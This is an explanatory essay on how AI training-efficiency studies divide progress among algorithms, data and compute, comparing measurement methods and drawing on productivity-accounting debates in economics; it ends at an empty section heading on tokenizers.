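# Where the boundary lies between algorithms, data and compute in AI efficiency accounting

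## Training compute, effective compute and the residual called algorithmic progress

AI efficiency accounting tries to measure how much computation it takes to train an AI model to a given standard, and to explain why that amount falls from year to year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. It attributes the whole reduction to algorithmic progress, the usual name for such savings. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI describes the term as probably a misnomer, because much of the saving may come from better training data. Researchers have no agreed rule for whether filtering, mixing, labeling or generating data counts as an algorithm, a separate input or a use of compute.

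### A training run and what it costs

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers and data workers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model then processes enormous amounts of this data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower data sets, human feedback or tasks with checkable answers.

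Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The corpus is all the training material, and data curation means extracting, filtering, selecting and mixing existing material to build it. The training recipe is everything else that defines the run, apart from its size: the network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights), the schedule and the settings.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive a shortcut for it. To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the network to find out how each weight should change costs about twice that, so another four. Six operations per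 parameter per token, over N parameters and D tokens, give

C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^9) × (8.3 × 10^10), or roughly 10^21 FLOP.

The shortcut is rough. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and also some computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, which was small for the models they studied. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Chinchilla, the other well-known scaling study, counted all parameters. Two other omissions matter more for data accounting. D only counts tokens, so training on 83 billion tokens of textbook prose takes the same compute as training on 83 billion tokens of advertising copy. And C covers only the training run, so it excludes any FLOP used beforehand to choose or write those tokens.

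### Yardsticks and scaling laws

Claiming that one model matches another requires a measure of performance, and the traditional one is loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a test text, and lower is better. The result depends on which text is used. The best-known scaling study, by Kaplan and colleagues, used WebText2, a corpus that had already been filtered. It consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points of "karma", a threshold that served as a rough sign that people found the page worthwhile.

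The other common measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score a model. Benchmarks come closer to measuring what users want from a model, but they are also easier to game. The Epoch AI essay warns that developers can tune a model to score well without improving it as much in real use, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Efficiency accounting depends on performance improving regularly with scale. Under a scaling law, loss falls by the same proportion each time a developer multiplies training compute by the same factor. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, provided the developer picks a sensible model size and does not run short of data. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits curves of the same family to benchmark pass rates, so benchmark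 scores can be used in place of loss. From such a curve, a researcher can estimate how much compute the same training recipe and corpus would need to reach a given performance level.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Reading the curve backward gives a common currency for improvements that otherwise have no common unit. Ten points on a mathematics test and a small drop in loss are hard to compare directly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into a compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

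1. Train a model with compute C, without the innovation, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the innovation, and record the new, higher performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose an old method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, a gain of 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, measured in old-method FLOP. The new run therefore has an effective compute of 4 × 2.5 × 10^20 = 10^21 FLOP. If the developer uses the full 10^21 FLOP on the new method, effective compute rises to 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

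Algorithmic gains compound from a reference date and become huge over a decade. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) extrapolate a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. They multiply this by a roughly millionfold increase in physical compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. They are wary of the 22,000-fold figure because their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain.

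The size of a single gain depends on the benchmark used to measure it, and can also depend on the scale of the training run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that further training a language model on a carefully cleaned set of scientific and technical text produced a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The Epoch AI essay reports the resulting gain as 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. A gain that changes with the size of the run is scale-dependent, and is incomplete if quoted without a scale.

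Suppose the new run in the example also used a different corpus, because the team had filtered out the worst of its web pages. What does the 4 measure then?

The fourfold gain is real, since the team reaches the old score with a quarter of the FLOP, but it combines the effects of the recipe and the corpus. Isolating the recipe's contribution would require training with the new recipe on the old corpus. If that run needed 5 × 10^20 FLOP, the recipe alone would have a gain of 2, and moving to the filtered corpus would have supplied the other factor of 2. The reverse experiment, using the old recipe on the filtered corpus, may not give the same split. The total should also include the compute used for filtering. If scoring the web pages took 5 × 10^19 FLOP, the new method used 3 × 10^20 FLOP in total and the gain is 3.3.

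For most past models, nobody has published the extra runs, so studies of long-run trends rely on the models that developers happened to train. According to the Epoch AI essay, these records provide little evidence about what would have happened with a different combination of scale and technique. The essay uses "software progress" for the combined saving from algorithms and data. This is useful because it reserves "algorithmic progress" for gains from better recipes alone. With the invented numbers above, software progress is 4 and algorithmic progress is 2.

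### Efficiency as a residual

Without experiments that separate the sources of improvement, researchers usually estimate efficiency gains by subtraction. They measure how much models improved, work out how much of the improvement greater scale should have produced, and call the remainder algorithmic progress.

Economists have done the same with national output since the 1950s. In the version due to Robert Solow, which Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, sets out, one starts from the growth rate of output and subtracts the growth rates of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income:

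residual = growth of output − (capital share × growth of capital) − (labor share × growth of labor).

The remainder is the Solow residual, or growth in total factor productivity. Under Solow's assumptions, it equals the rate at which the economy gets better at turning inputs into output. Hulten writes that in practice it combines wanted components, such as technical and organizational innovation, with unwanted ones, such as measurement error and omitted variables. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a measure of ignorance, and recalled in *Search for the Sources of Growth* that it was "clearly not a measure of the advance of applied knowledge alone".

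Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, timed more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on professional tasks, most of them with help from one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut the time by about 8.3 percent. He estimates that growth in training compute accounted for 4.8 points of that, and he calls the other 3.5 points algorithmic progress, "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". This residual includes better data, by his own description, and whatever users learned about working with the tools. The split is also uncertain, because the compute effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero and the 4.8 points may already contain some of the benefit of better methods, since the larger models in such a sample tend to be newer.

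Ho and colleagues use a more elaborate form of subtraction, fitting a scaling law with a time trend to more than 200 models, but they face the same difficulty. They know how many tokens each model was trained on but not how good those tokens were, and they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish better data from algorithms that make better use of data. The time trend therefore includes the effect of anything that improved over time but was not measured as an input.

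Measuring inputs more accurately can remove most of a residual, as Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) found for the United States private economy from 1945 to 1965 in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*. With conventional measures, growth in inputs explained 52.4 percent of growth in output. After they corrected the accounts one error at a time, inputs explained 96.7 percent, and estimated productivity growth had fallen from 1.60 percent a year to 0.10. The last correction is the closest parallel to data quality. Instead of treating every hour of work as equal, they weighted hours by the worker's schooling, with relative pay as the weight, and this step alone raised the explained share from 82.7 to 96.7 percent. The corrections barely changed the measured growth of output, but they attributed most of what had been counted as productivity growth to inputs.

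In *A Perspective on What We Know About the Sources of Productivity Growth*, Griliches (2001) admits to "some of our overreaching" in his work with Jorgenson and says that a significant unexplained part remained after a fellow economist, Edward Denison, corrected it. The episode still makes it plausible that a data-quality term would substantially reduce measured algorithmic progress. It also suggests why such a term is hard to build. Jorgenson and Griliches could look up what a college graduate earned relative to someone who had left school at fourteen. Tokens have no equivalent of wage data, so a researcher who wants to compare the value of tokens from two corpora generally has to train models on both.

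### What is in dispute

Most of the difficulty in separating algorithms, data and compute comes from five items. A filter is software, often a small trained model, that decides which documents stay in the corpus, so it is an algorithm whose only product is data. A mixture is the proportions in which a corpus draws on web pages, code, books and other sources, and a team may choose it by hand or with an optimization procedure that itself uses compute. Human labels are answers, ratings and corrections that people write for training, and developers buy them much like any other input. Data engineering labor is the work of building and cleaning corpora, and the staff who do it may be in the same research group as the people designing optimizers. Synthetic data is material that one model generates to train another, and the usual convention is to leave the compute that went into the first model out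 of the second model's total.

The classification matters because a forecaster who extends the efficiency trend assumes that its causes will continue. Better recipes, bought data and machine-generated data have different costs and may run out at different times. The classification matters most for predictions about AI systems that speed up AI research. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency is part of the loop through which AI improves itself, while data is a separate input whose shortage can limit the loop.

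## What published efficiency studies count as algorithmic

The first widely cited study of AI training efficiency used the same training images for every model, so differences in data could not affect its results. Later studies let the training data vary, and most counted the effect of better data as "algorithmic", usually because their methods could not separate it.

### Progress on a fixed set of images

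Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute it took to train a network to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The target was 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, meaning that the correct label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1 percent of images. They retrained a series of published architectures, mostly from open-source code, and calculated the compute for each by multiplying the FLOP per image, the number of images in the training set, and the number of passes through the set needed to reach the target. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute required fell by a factor of 44, which is a halving every 16 months, or a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

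None of the 44-fold gain can come from better data, because the images and labels never changed. Of the well-known figures, it comes closest to measuring algorithmic progress in the narrow sense. EfficientNet, the most efficient model in the comparison, needed 22 times fewer passes over the images than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, which together give the factor of 44. Hernandez and Brown call the reduction in passes "data efficiency", meaning that the model learned faster from the same images.

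Hernandez and Brown also credit part of the gain to "appropriate scaling", or choosing a network of the right size for the target accuracy. Shrinking ResNet-50, which was designed for higher accuracy, cut the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 2.1. So they already counted a decision about model size as algorithmic in 2020. But they treated data quantity as part of scale. When they define effective compute, they imagine scaling up an old model with more compute, more parameters and whatever extra data it needs to avoid overfitting (memorizing its training examples instead of learning from them).

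The 44-fold figure covers only the final training run. EfficientNet's design came partly from architecture search, in which software tries out many candidate designs, and the figure excludes the compute for that search. It also depends on how long the AlexNet team trained the original model. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

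OpenAI then invited other researchers to submit results, so it had to specify what data they could train on. Its *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* allows only ImageNet as training data for the vision benchmark. It rules out other images and human captions but permits automated augmentation, in which software makes altered copies of existing images, for instance by cropping or flipping them. These rules therefore count automated augmentation as part of the algorithm and human captions as data.

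For translation, unlike the other half of its table, the same tracker places no restrictions on training data for new entries. A team could therefore beat the record by using better sentence pairs, and the improvement would count as algorithmic efficiency. The largest translation gain listed, 61-fold in three years, comes from replacing an earlier architecture with the transformer, so better data may not have contributed to it.

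### Counting images and tokens

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) compared models by their accuracy on ImageNet, but did not restrict training to the ImageNet training set. They fitted a statistical model to published results for more than a hundred models, with accuracy depending on training compute, the number of training images and the year. They count as algorithmic progress the improvement over time that compute and the number of images don't explain.

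"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" divides algorithmic progress into compute-augmenting progress, which gets more out of each FLOP, and data-augmenting progress, which gets more out of each image. It estimates that the first expands the effective compute budget by about 101 percent a year and the second expands the effective data budget by about 38 percent. The 95 percent interval for the data estimate runs from −47 to +134 percent, so it is compatible with no progress. The paper's headline result is that compute requirements halve every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Halving every nine months is equivalent to a gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

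In this model, a blurry, mislabeled image counts as much as a clear, correctly labeled one. If developers moved to cleaner or more relevant images over the years, their models would score better than the number of images predicts, and the difference would count as algorithmic progress, probably of the data-augmenting kind. If the large new collections were instead worse per image than ImageNet, the fit would tend to underestimate the value of additional data. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25 percent of the improvement between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, a much larger model trained on far more images, to data scaling, which reflects the number of images but not their quality.

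The measured rate of progress also depends on the target. When Erdil and Besiroglu applied the fixed-target method to their own collection, compute requirements halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88 percent. These percentages count only the model's first guess, so they are not comparable with AlexNet's 79.1. High targets make progress look faster because early models would have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach them. Extra training data probably contributes too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite about 87 percent for a recent top model trained without extra images, so a comparison at 88 percent likely includes models trained on more images.

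Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. Their measured inputs were the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the publication date for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (with an uncertainty interval of roughly 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold reduction each year. The study covers only pre-training, and they say the rate reflects improvements in both algorithms and data.

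They attribute 16.8 percent of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to using data more efficiently, 2.1 percent to using parameters more efficiently, and the rest to scale. In vision, Erdil and Besiroglu had found very little data-augmenting progress. Better corpora would produce a pattern like the one in language, but so would algorithms that learn more from each token, so the results don't show which of the two was more important. Epoch AI also reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters, while the overall rate of progress stayed fairly stable.

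The threefold rate includes gains from better data only to the extent that they improve prediction of the test texts, which are encyclopedia and newspaper prose. A developer who adds worked mathematics problems and computer code to a corpus may make the model far more useful without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia.

### The Chinchilla rule and the missing data term

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* relies mainly on experiments instead of historical records. It defines a training algorithm as everything except compute, and gives architecture, optimizers and the balance between data and parameters as examples. Taken literally, this definition would include the corpus, but every model in the experiments trains on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with the same tokenizer, and performance is measured by loss on held-out C4 text. The source of the data is therefore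 fixed, as in Hernandez and Brown, though the number of tokens varies.

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any additional compute to enlarge the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Following it requires no change to the architecture, the optimizer or the kind of text.

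The paper's formulas can be used to calculate the rule's effect. Kaplan's advice for a budget of 10^23 FLOP is to train a model with about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 6 billion parameters reaches the same loss after 385 billion tokens, using 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The second run uses about a seventh of the compute and about five times as much text.

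*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts the whole saving as algorithmic. There is a good case for this, because any developer can apply the rule once it is published, and Hernandez and Brown had already treated the choice of model size in the same way. But a developer who has only 75 billion suitable tokens cannot get the full saving. An economist might describe the change as a move to a cheaper mix of inputs, with more data and less compute, and would want the accounts to include the extra data. The paper's accounts leave it out because they count only compute.

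The size of the saving depends on scale. Ho and colleagues put it at two- to fourfold for the largest models of their time. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from 2025, gives nearly tenfold, while the current revision gives 3.7-fold as part of a total that stops in 2023. Most of the difference between the versions seems to come from the size of the training runs considered. The paper's formula yields about 3.4-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 9.4-fold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the first version's figure for the 2025 frontier.

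That total has also changed, from a 6,930-fold efficiency gain for 2012 to 2023 in the first version, or 2.23-fold a year, to 3,360-fold in the current revision, or about 2.1-fold a year. The annual rate changes little because the gain is spread over eleven years. In both versions, most of the gain comes from two scale-dependent changes, the move from the LSTM to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

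Neither total includes gains from better data, because loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different corpora. The paper instead uses published comparisons to conclude that most common web data sets are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. It also mentions a tenfold gain that the creators of one data set reported. The factor of three may understate the historical change, since the comparisons are among modern data sets and don't include what developers used in 2012.

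Moving the boundary changes the total by a factor of three to four. Counting the Chinchilla rule as a decision about data reduces the current total from 3,360 to about 910, or 1.9-fold a year. Keeping the rule and adding the full factor of three for data raises it to about 10,000, or 2.3-fold a year. Both calculations assume that separate gains multiply, which the paper's own experiments on combined changes give reason to doubt. The uncertainty in the experiments is larger, because the models had at most a few tens of millions of parameters and the total extrapolates from them to runs many thousands of times larger. If the measured difference in how LSTMs and transformers scale is off by 25 percent, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even with the small-scale results held fixed.

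The current revision includes data in one other figure. For small models, at around 10^15 FLOP, the paper multiplies a measured gain of 7.9 by estimates from other studies and arrives at 75.8. Without the factor of three for data, the figure would be about 25. The 3,360 figure excludes data, so comparing it directly with 75.8 is not a like-for-like measure of how much algorithmic gains grow with scale.

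The 22,000-fold gain from Ho and colleagues covers 2014 to 2023, but the paper compares it with its own gains since 2012, so the gap between that figure and these totals doesn't reliably measure what data contributed. The first version finds a remaining factor of 3.18 and names data selection as one possible explanation, along with better tokenizers and many small innovations. With the current total, the factor becomes 6.5. If the compute needed halved every eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be closer to 28. A factor of three for data would explain only a modest part of that.

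### One label or three terms

The simplest response to this confusion is to use one label for everything, such as "software progress". Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, by the lead author of the 2024 language-model study, applies that label to both a new way of encoding word positions and the filtering of training data. The central estimates it collects, which cover only or mostly pre-training, range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The essay's own best guess, which also includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

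It seems unlikely that better recipes alone produced a rate that high. The essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. The essay attributes the difference to better data and gains that depend on scale, though these may not account for the full factor of a million. Some of the studies it surveys tried to exclude models trained on the output of other models and still found very fast progress, which weakens at least one version of the data explanation.

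A joint label does no harm when the question is only how fast the total is growing. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether developers with small, fixed budgets can eventually catch up with those that spend more every year. They use a single coefficient, g_a, for the yearly growth from "algorithmic and data progress". With g_h for the yearly improvement in hardware and C₀ for initial effective compute, a developer on a fixed budget has, after t years,

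(g_a × g_h)^t × C₀.

The expression for a frontier developer is the same, but with one more factor inside the brackets, g_i, for the growth of its spending on compute. The calculation doesn't depend on how much of g_a comes from data. Four of the researchers also worked on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which excludes data from its main total, so even one research group draws the boundary differently for different purposes.

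The model assumes that both kinds of developer benefit equally from g_a. This is reasonable for a published optimizer or scaling rule, which anyone can copy, but less reasonable for a private corpus or for answers that a company has paid experts to write. If much of g_a comes from such data, developers on small budgets will not get all of it, and the model will make their position look better than it is.

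Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses another broad term. In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek, he calls an innovation a "compute multiplier" if it lets a developer get the same result for less, and guesses that such innovations add up to about a fourfold gain each year. It is unclear whether he includes data. His examples are a change to the transformer and a more efficient way of running a model on its hardware, and he compares his guess with the 1.68-fold annual rate from Hernandez and Brown, who held data fixed. These details suggest that he excludes data, but his definition would cover anything that lowers the cost of a given result, including a better corpus. The Epoch AI essay cites him in support of its estimate for algorithms and data together, so it seems to interpret his term broadly. He also measures the saving in dollars, so some of his multiplier may come from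 better use of hardware, which leaves the number of FLOP unchanged.

The alternative is to divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, the three factors Hernandez and Brown listed at the start of their paper. The argument for separating data is that developers may have gained more from their corpora than from new architectures and optimizers. For example, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) have similar architectures, but Qwen3 performs far better, and its training data contained much more material resembling benchmark tasks. The comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3 also trained on many more tokens and therefore used more compute for a given model size.

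Forecasters already treat data as separate from algorithms when they discuss limits on progress. Bengio and colleagues say that bottlenecks in data or energy might slow progress before 2030. A data bottleneck is hard to represent in a model that counts better data as part of a steadily growing algorithmic term.

Counting data as a third term, separate from algorithms and compute, also causes problems. If good data means data that resembles the test, its measured contribution will change with the benchmark, probably more than an optimizer's would. Some advances belong under both algorithms and data. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, for example, needs both a training method and a large supply of problems, and neither is much use without the other.

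### The studies side by side

The annual rates below describe different quantities, and only the first and fourth hold the source of the training data fixed.

| Study | Held fixed | Measured inputs | Yardstick | Where data quality goes | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training images and labels | FLOP of the final run | 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | Nowhere: the images never change | 44-fold, 2012–2019 (1.7× a year) |
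| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet test | FLOP, number of images, year | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Into the yearly trend, as algorithmic progress | Compute halves every 9 months (2.5× a year) |
| Ho and colleagues | Test texts | Parameters, tokens, publication date | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | Into the algorithmic rate, as they acknowledge | Compute halves every 8 months (about 3× a year) |
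| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (current revision) | Source of the text and tokenizer, but not the number of tokens | FLOP | Loss on C4 web text | Outside the main total; put at 3× or less | 3,360-fold, 2012–2023 (2.1× a year) |
| Epoch AI | Level of capability | Mostly training compute and release date | Mostly benchmarks | Into "software progress" | Best guess of 10× a year |
| Fogelson and colleagues | Not applicable: a theoretical model | Spending on compute, hardware efficiency | Any measure that rises with compute | Into g_a, together with algorithms | No estimate of the rate |

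## Tests for telling an algorithm from a data input

In most of the studies above, what counts as algorithmic depends on what the method could measure. Researchers and economists have used four tests that could instead sort improvements by their nature. An improvement might count as algorithmic if it remains when the corpus stays the same, if other developers can acquire it as knowledge, if nobody has to pay for it again, or if it works without a change in the data. All four tests are reasonable, but they give different results even for an ordinary tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

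### Holding the corpus fixed

If two training runs use the same corpus and the second needs less compute, better data cannot be the reason. Hernandez and Brown used this reasoning for images, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses it for text. Competitions apply it most explicitly, because organizers must decide in advance what entrants may change.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. The rules, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's documentation from February 2025, let entrants change almost anything except "the underlying streams of tokens". Between May 2024 and early 2025, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3, and the number of training tokens from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.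 Because the token streams are fixed, neither saving can come from better text. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) still includes this rule in its instructions for judging training scripts, and adds that a script must not change what the reported loss means.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) fixes a training recipe at each scale and lets entrants change only the data. In one track, they select documents from a pool of web pages. In the other, they may also add documents from elsewhere, including pages they have collected themselves. *DataComp* (2023), an earlier contest for models that match images with captions, forbids entrants in its filtering track to change the architecture, optimizer, settings, compute budget or number of training steps. Because entrants can change only the data, any gain under these rules counts as a data gain.

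The two kinds of contest do not settle whether a filter counts as an algorithm or as data, because the answer depends on where the organizers freeze the pipeline, and the test does not specify that point. If the raw pool is fixed, a better filter passes the test and counts as an algorithm. If the finished corpus is fixed, nobody can use the new filter, and its benefit counts as data. *DataComp-LM* describes the entries in its filtering track as algorithms for selecting data. *DataComp* requires only a list of the chosen examples and makes publishing the selection code optional, so an entry there is a piece of data.

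It is also hard to hold one side completely fixed while changing the other. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses the *DataComp* recipe to measure how well AI agents choose training data. The model always processes 12.8 million image-caption pairs, counting repeats, however few the agent keeps. That is about 1.5 passes through the full pool of 8.77 million pairs, but nearly six if the agent keeps a quarter of the pool. The number of passes is normally a training setting, so an agent that only selects data also changes the training schedule.

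The speedrun has the opposite problem, because times can fall without a better recipe. One record fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes when an entrant upgraded PyTorch, the software library that runs the training code. The upgrade probably made the chips do the same number of FLOP faster. Holding the corpus fixed rules out better data as the explanation for a gain, but the gain can still come from faster software as well as a better recipe.

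### Copying

A developer can use a new optimizer the same day they read about it, but they still have to obtain, license or rebuild a good corpus after reading about one. This difference matters when asking whether small developers can keep up with large ones.

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, distinguish ideas from data by their role in production. An idea, which Paul Romer defined in 1990 as a set of instructions for making something, is a production function, meaning a way of turning inputs into output. Data is a factor of production, one of the inputs. Labeled images, for example, are useful for building a classifier but contain no instructions for building one. Both ideas and data are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once, so nonrivalry can't tell them apart. Any number of firms can train on the same million labeled images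 without using them up.

In the simplest version of their model, a firm with L workers and an amount of data D produces

Y = D^η × L,

where η (eta) measures how much data matters. Suppose η is 0.1 and ten firms with equal amounts of data, none of it overlapping, pool what they have. Each then has ten times as much, and each produces 10^0.1, or about 1.26 times, as much as before with the same workforce. No firm has given anything up. D multiplies the productivity of labor, which is exactly what the level of technology does in an ordinary growth model. An accountant who measured only workers and output would see productivity rise by 26 percent and might well call it technical progress.

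The copying test therefore has to depend on excludability, because nonrivalry cannot separate data from algorithms. Jones and Tonetti suggest that owners can keep data to themselves more easily than ideas. Engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs, whereas a firm can encrypt a large data set and monitor who uses it. Their example is self-driving cars, where the idea of machine learning is public but each company keeps its driving data private.

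That is usually true, but there are many exceptions. Anyone can download FineWeb, while a company may keep a training method secret for years. Even a carefully selected corpus can be easy to copy. A *DataComp* entry is a list of identifiers that anyone with access to the public pool can use to rebuild the selection. A strict copying test would reclassify a private corpus as an algorithm once its owner released it, even though its effect on training had not changed. The test is therefore useful for identifying who benefits from an improvement but unreliable for classifying it.

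### Paying again

One test treats an algorithm as an idea that someone pays for once, and data as an input that costs more the more of it a developer uses. An optimizer that halves the compute for one training run will do the same for the next at no extra charge, but a developer who wants another billion tokens of expert writing has to pay for them.

The principle comes from growth accounting. Jorgenson and Griliches adopt Abramovitz's definition of productivity growth as the effect of "costless" advances in technology and organization, with cost as "the touchstone" of an input. If firms pay extra for better inputs, the improvement counts as part of the inputs. They therefore corrected hours of work for schooling, the step that did most to bring their residual close to zero.

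Their correction works as follows. They divide workers into groups by schooling and calculate

growth of labor input = growth of total hours + Σ (pay share of group × growth of the group's share of hours).

The sum on the right is the growth in labor quality. If graduates work half the hours in a workforce and earn twice as much per hour as everyone else, they receive two-thirds of all pay. When their share of hours rises from 50 to 51 percent, it grows by 2 percent and the others' share falls by 2 percent, so quality grows by (2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 2), or about 0.67 percent. Labor input therefore increases even if nobody works longer. In the American data, this measure of quality rose by between 0.6 and 1.2 percent a year in the periods they examined between 1940 and 1964.

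The same arithmetic would work for a corpus. If a token of textbook prose were worth two tokens of ordinary web text, raising the textbook share from 50 to 51 percent would increase the data input by 0.67 percent without adding a single token. Any gain from that change previously credited to algorithms would then be credited to data. The relative value of tokens is hard to establish, however, because tokens, unlike workers, have no wages from which to infer it.

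The economists' dispute over these corrections shows that a correction is more trustworthy when it is applied only to the inputs it was measured on. In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), Denison rejected Jorgenson and Griliches's claim that inputs explained nearly all growth. He did not object to their schooling correction, and his own index of workers' education grew at the same rate as theirs, 0.75 percent a year from 1950 to 1962. He objected mainly to their correction for how intensively firms used their equipment. Jorgenson and Griliches had estimated that factory machinery driven by electric motors was running for longer hours, and had applied the same growth rate to all capital and land, including houses and farmland. This lowered estimated productivity growth by 0.58 percentage points a year. Denison calculated that applying the estimate only to the machines it described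 would have lowered it by about 0.03.

An AI study could easily make the same mistake by measuring how much one filtered corpus improves on its predecessor and applying that ratio to all training data used since. The schooling correction was more reliable because it used a separate pay figure for each group of workers.

Adjusting for quality in one place but not in others also misattributes progress. Griliches (1994), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, describes how American statisticians began to adjust computer prices for quality in 1986. Until then the official accounts had treated the prices as constant, and the new index fell by 15 percent or more a year. Because the statisticians did not adjust semiconductor prices in the same way, the accounts credited computer makers with progress that partly belonged to their chip suppliers. A study that counts tokens but ignores their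 quality similarly credits the designers of training recipes with work done by the people who built the corpus.

However, the nonrivalry of data weakens the cost test as a way of telling algorithms from data. A developer who has bought or built a corpus can train any number of later models on it without paying for it again, just as with an optimizer. New costs arise only when the developer needs more or newer text. Reusing a recipe also has costs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had to retune learning rates as model size changed, and warns that doing this thoroughly for very large models would be infeasible.

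Discovering an algorithm also costs money. Jorgenson and Griliches accept this, and conclude that knowledge accumulates under the same economic laws as capital. Denison replied that they had never estimated the cost of research, so their distinction between costly and costless advances had no effect on their figures. If anything that costs money counts as an input, AI research is an input too, and almost nothing is left to call algorithmic. The test is usable only if it is based on the cost of one more unit, and many existing corpora would then be classed with algorithms.

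### Working alone

A model with separate terms for algorithms and data assumes that each can change while the other stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each input by its elasticity, the percentage change in output from a 1 percent change in that input when all the others stay fixed. Experiments that change one component at a time make a similar assumption. Under the corresponding test, an improvement is algorithmic if it helps with the old data, and a data gain if it helps with the old algorithm.

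Some improvements require both an algorithm and particular data, and neither helps without the other. Reinforcement learning is the clearest example, because it needs both the tasks and the training method. The Chinchilla rule is also partly like this.

An elasticity can still exist in such cases. A laboratory that has both the tasks and the method can add 1 percent more tasks, or improve the method slightly, and measure the effect of each change. But it cannot use these small effects to divide the whole gain between the tasks and the method, because there would have been no gain if either had been missing.

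Changes that everyone calls algorithmic also commonly interact. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured several improvements to architecture and training one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. The measured gain was only 7.9 when the improvements were combined in one model. So the fact that a change doesn't work alone doesn't show that data is involved. It does suggest that multiplying separately measured gains can be misleading, whichever side of the boundary they come from.

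### The case of the tokenizer

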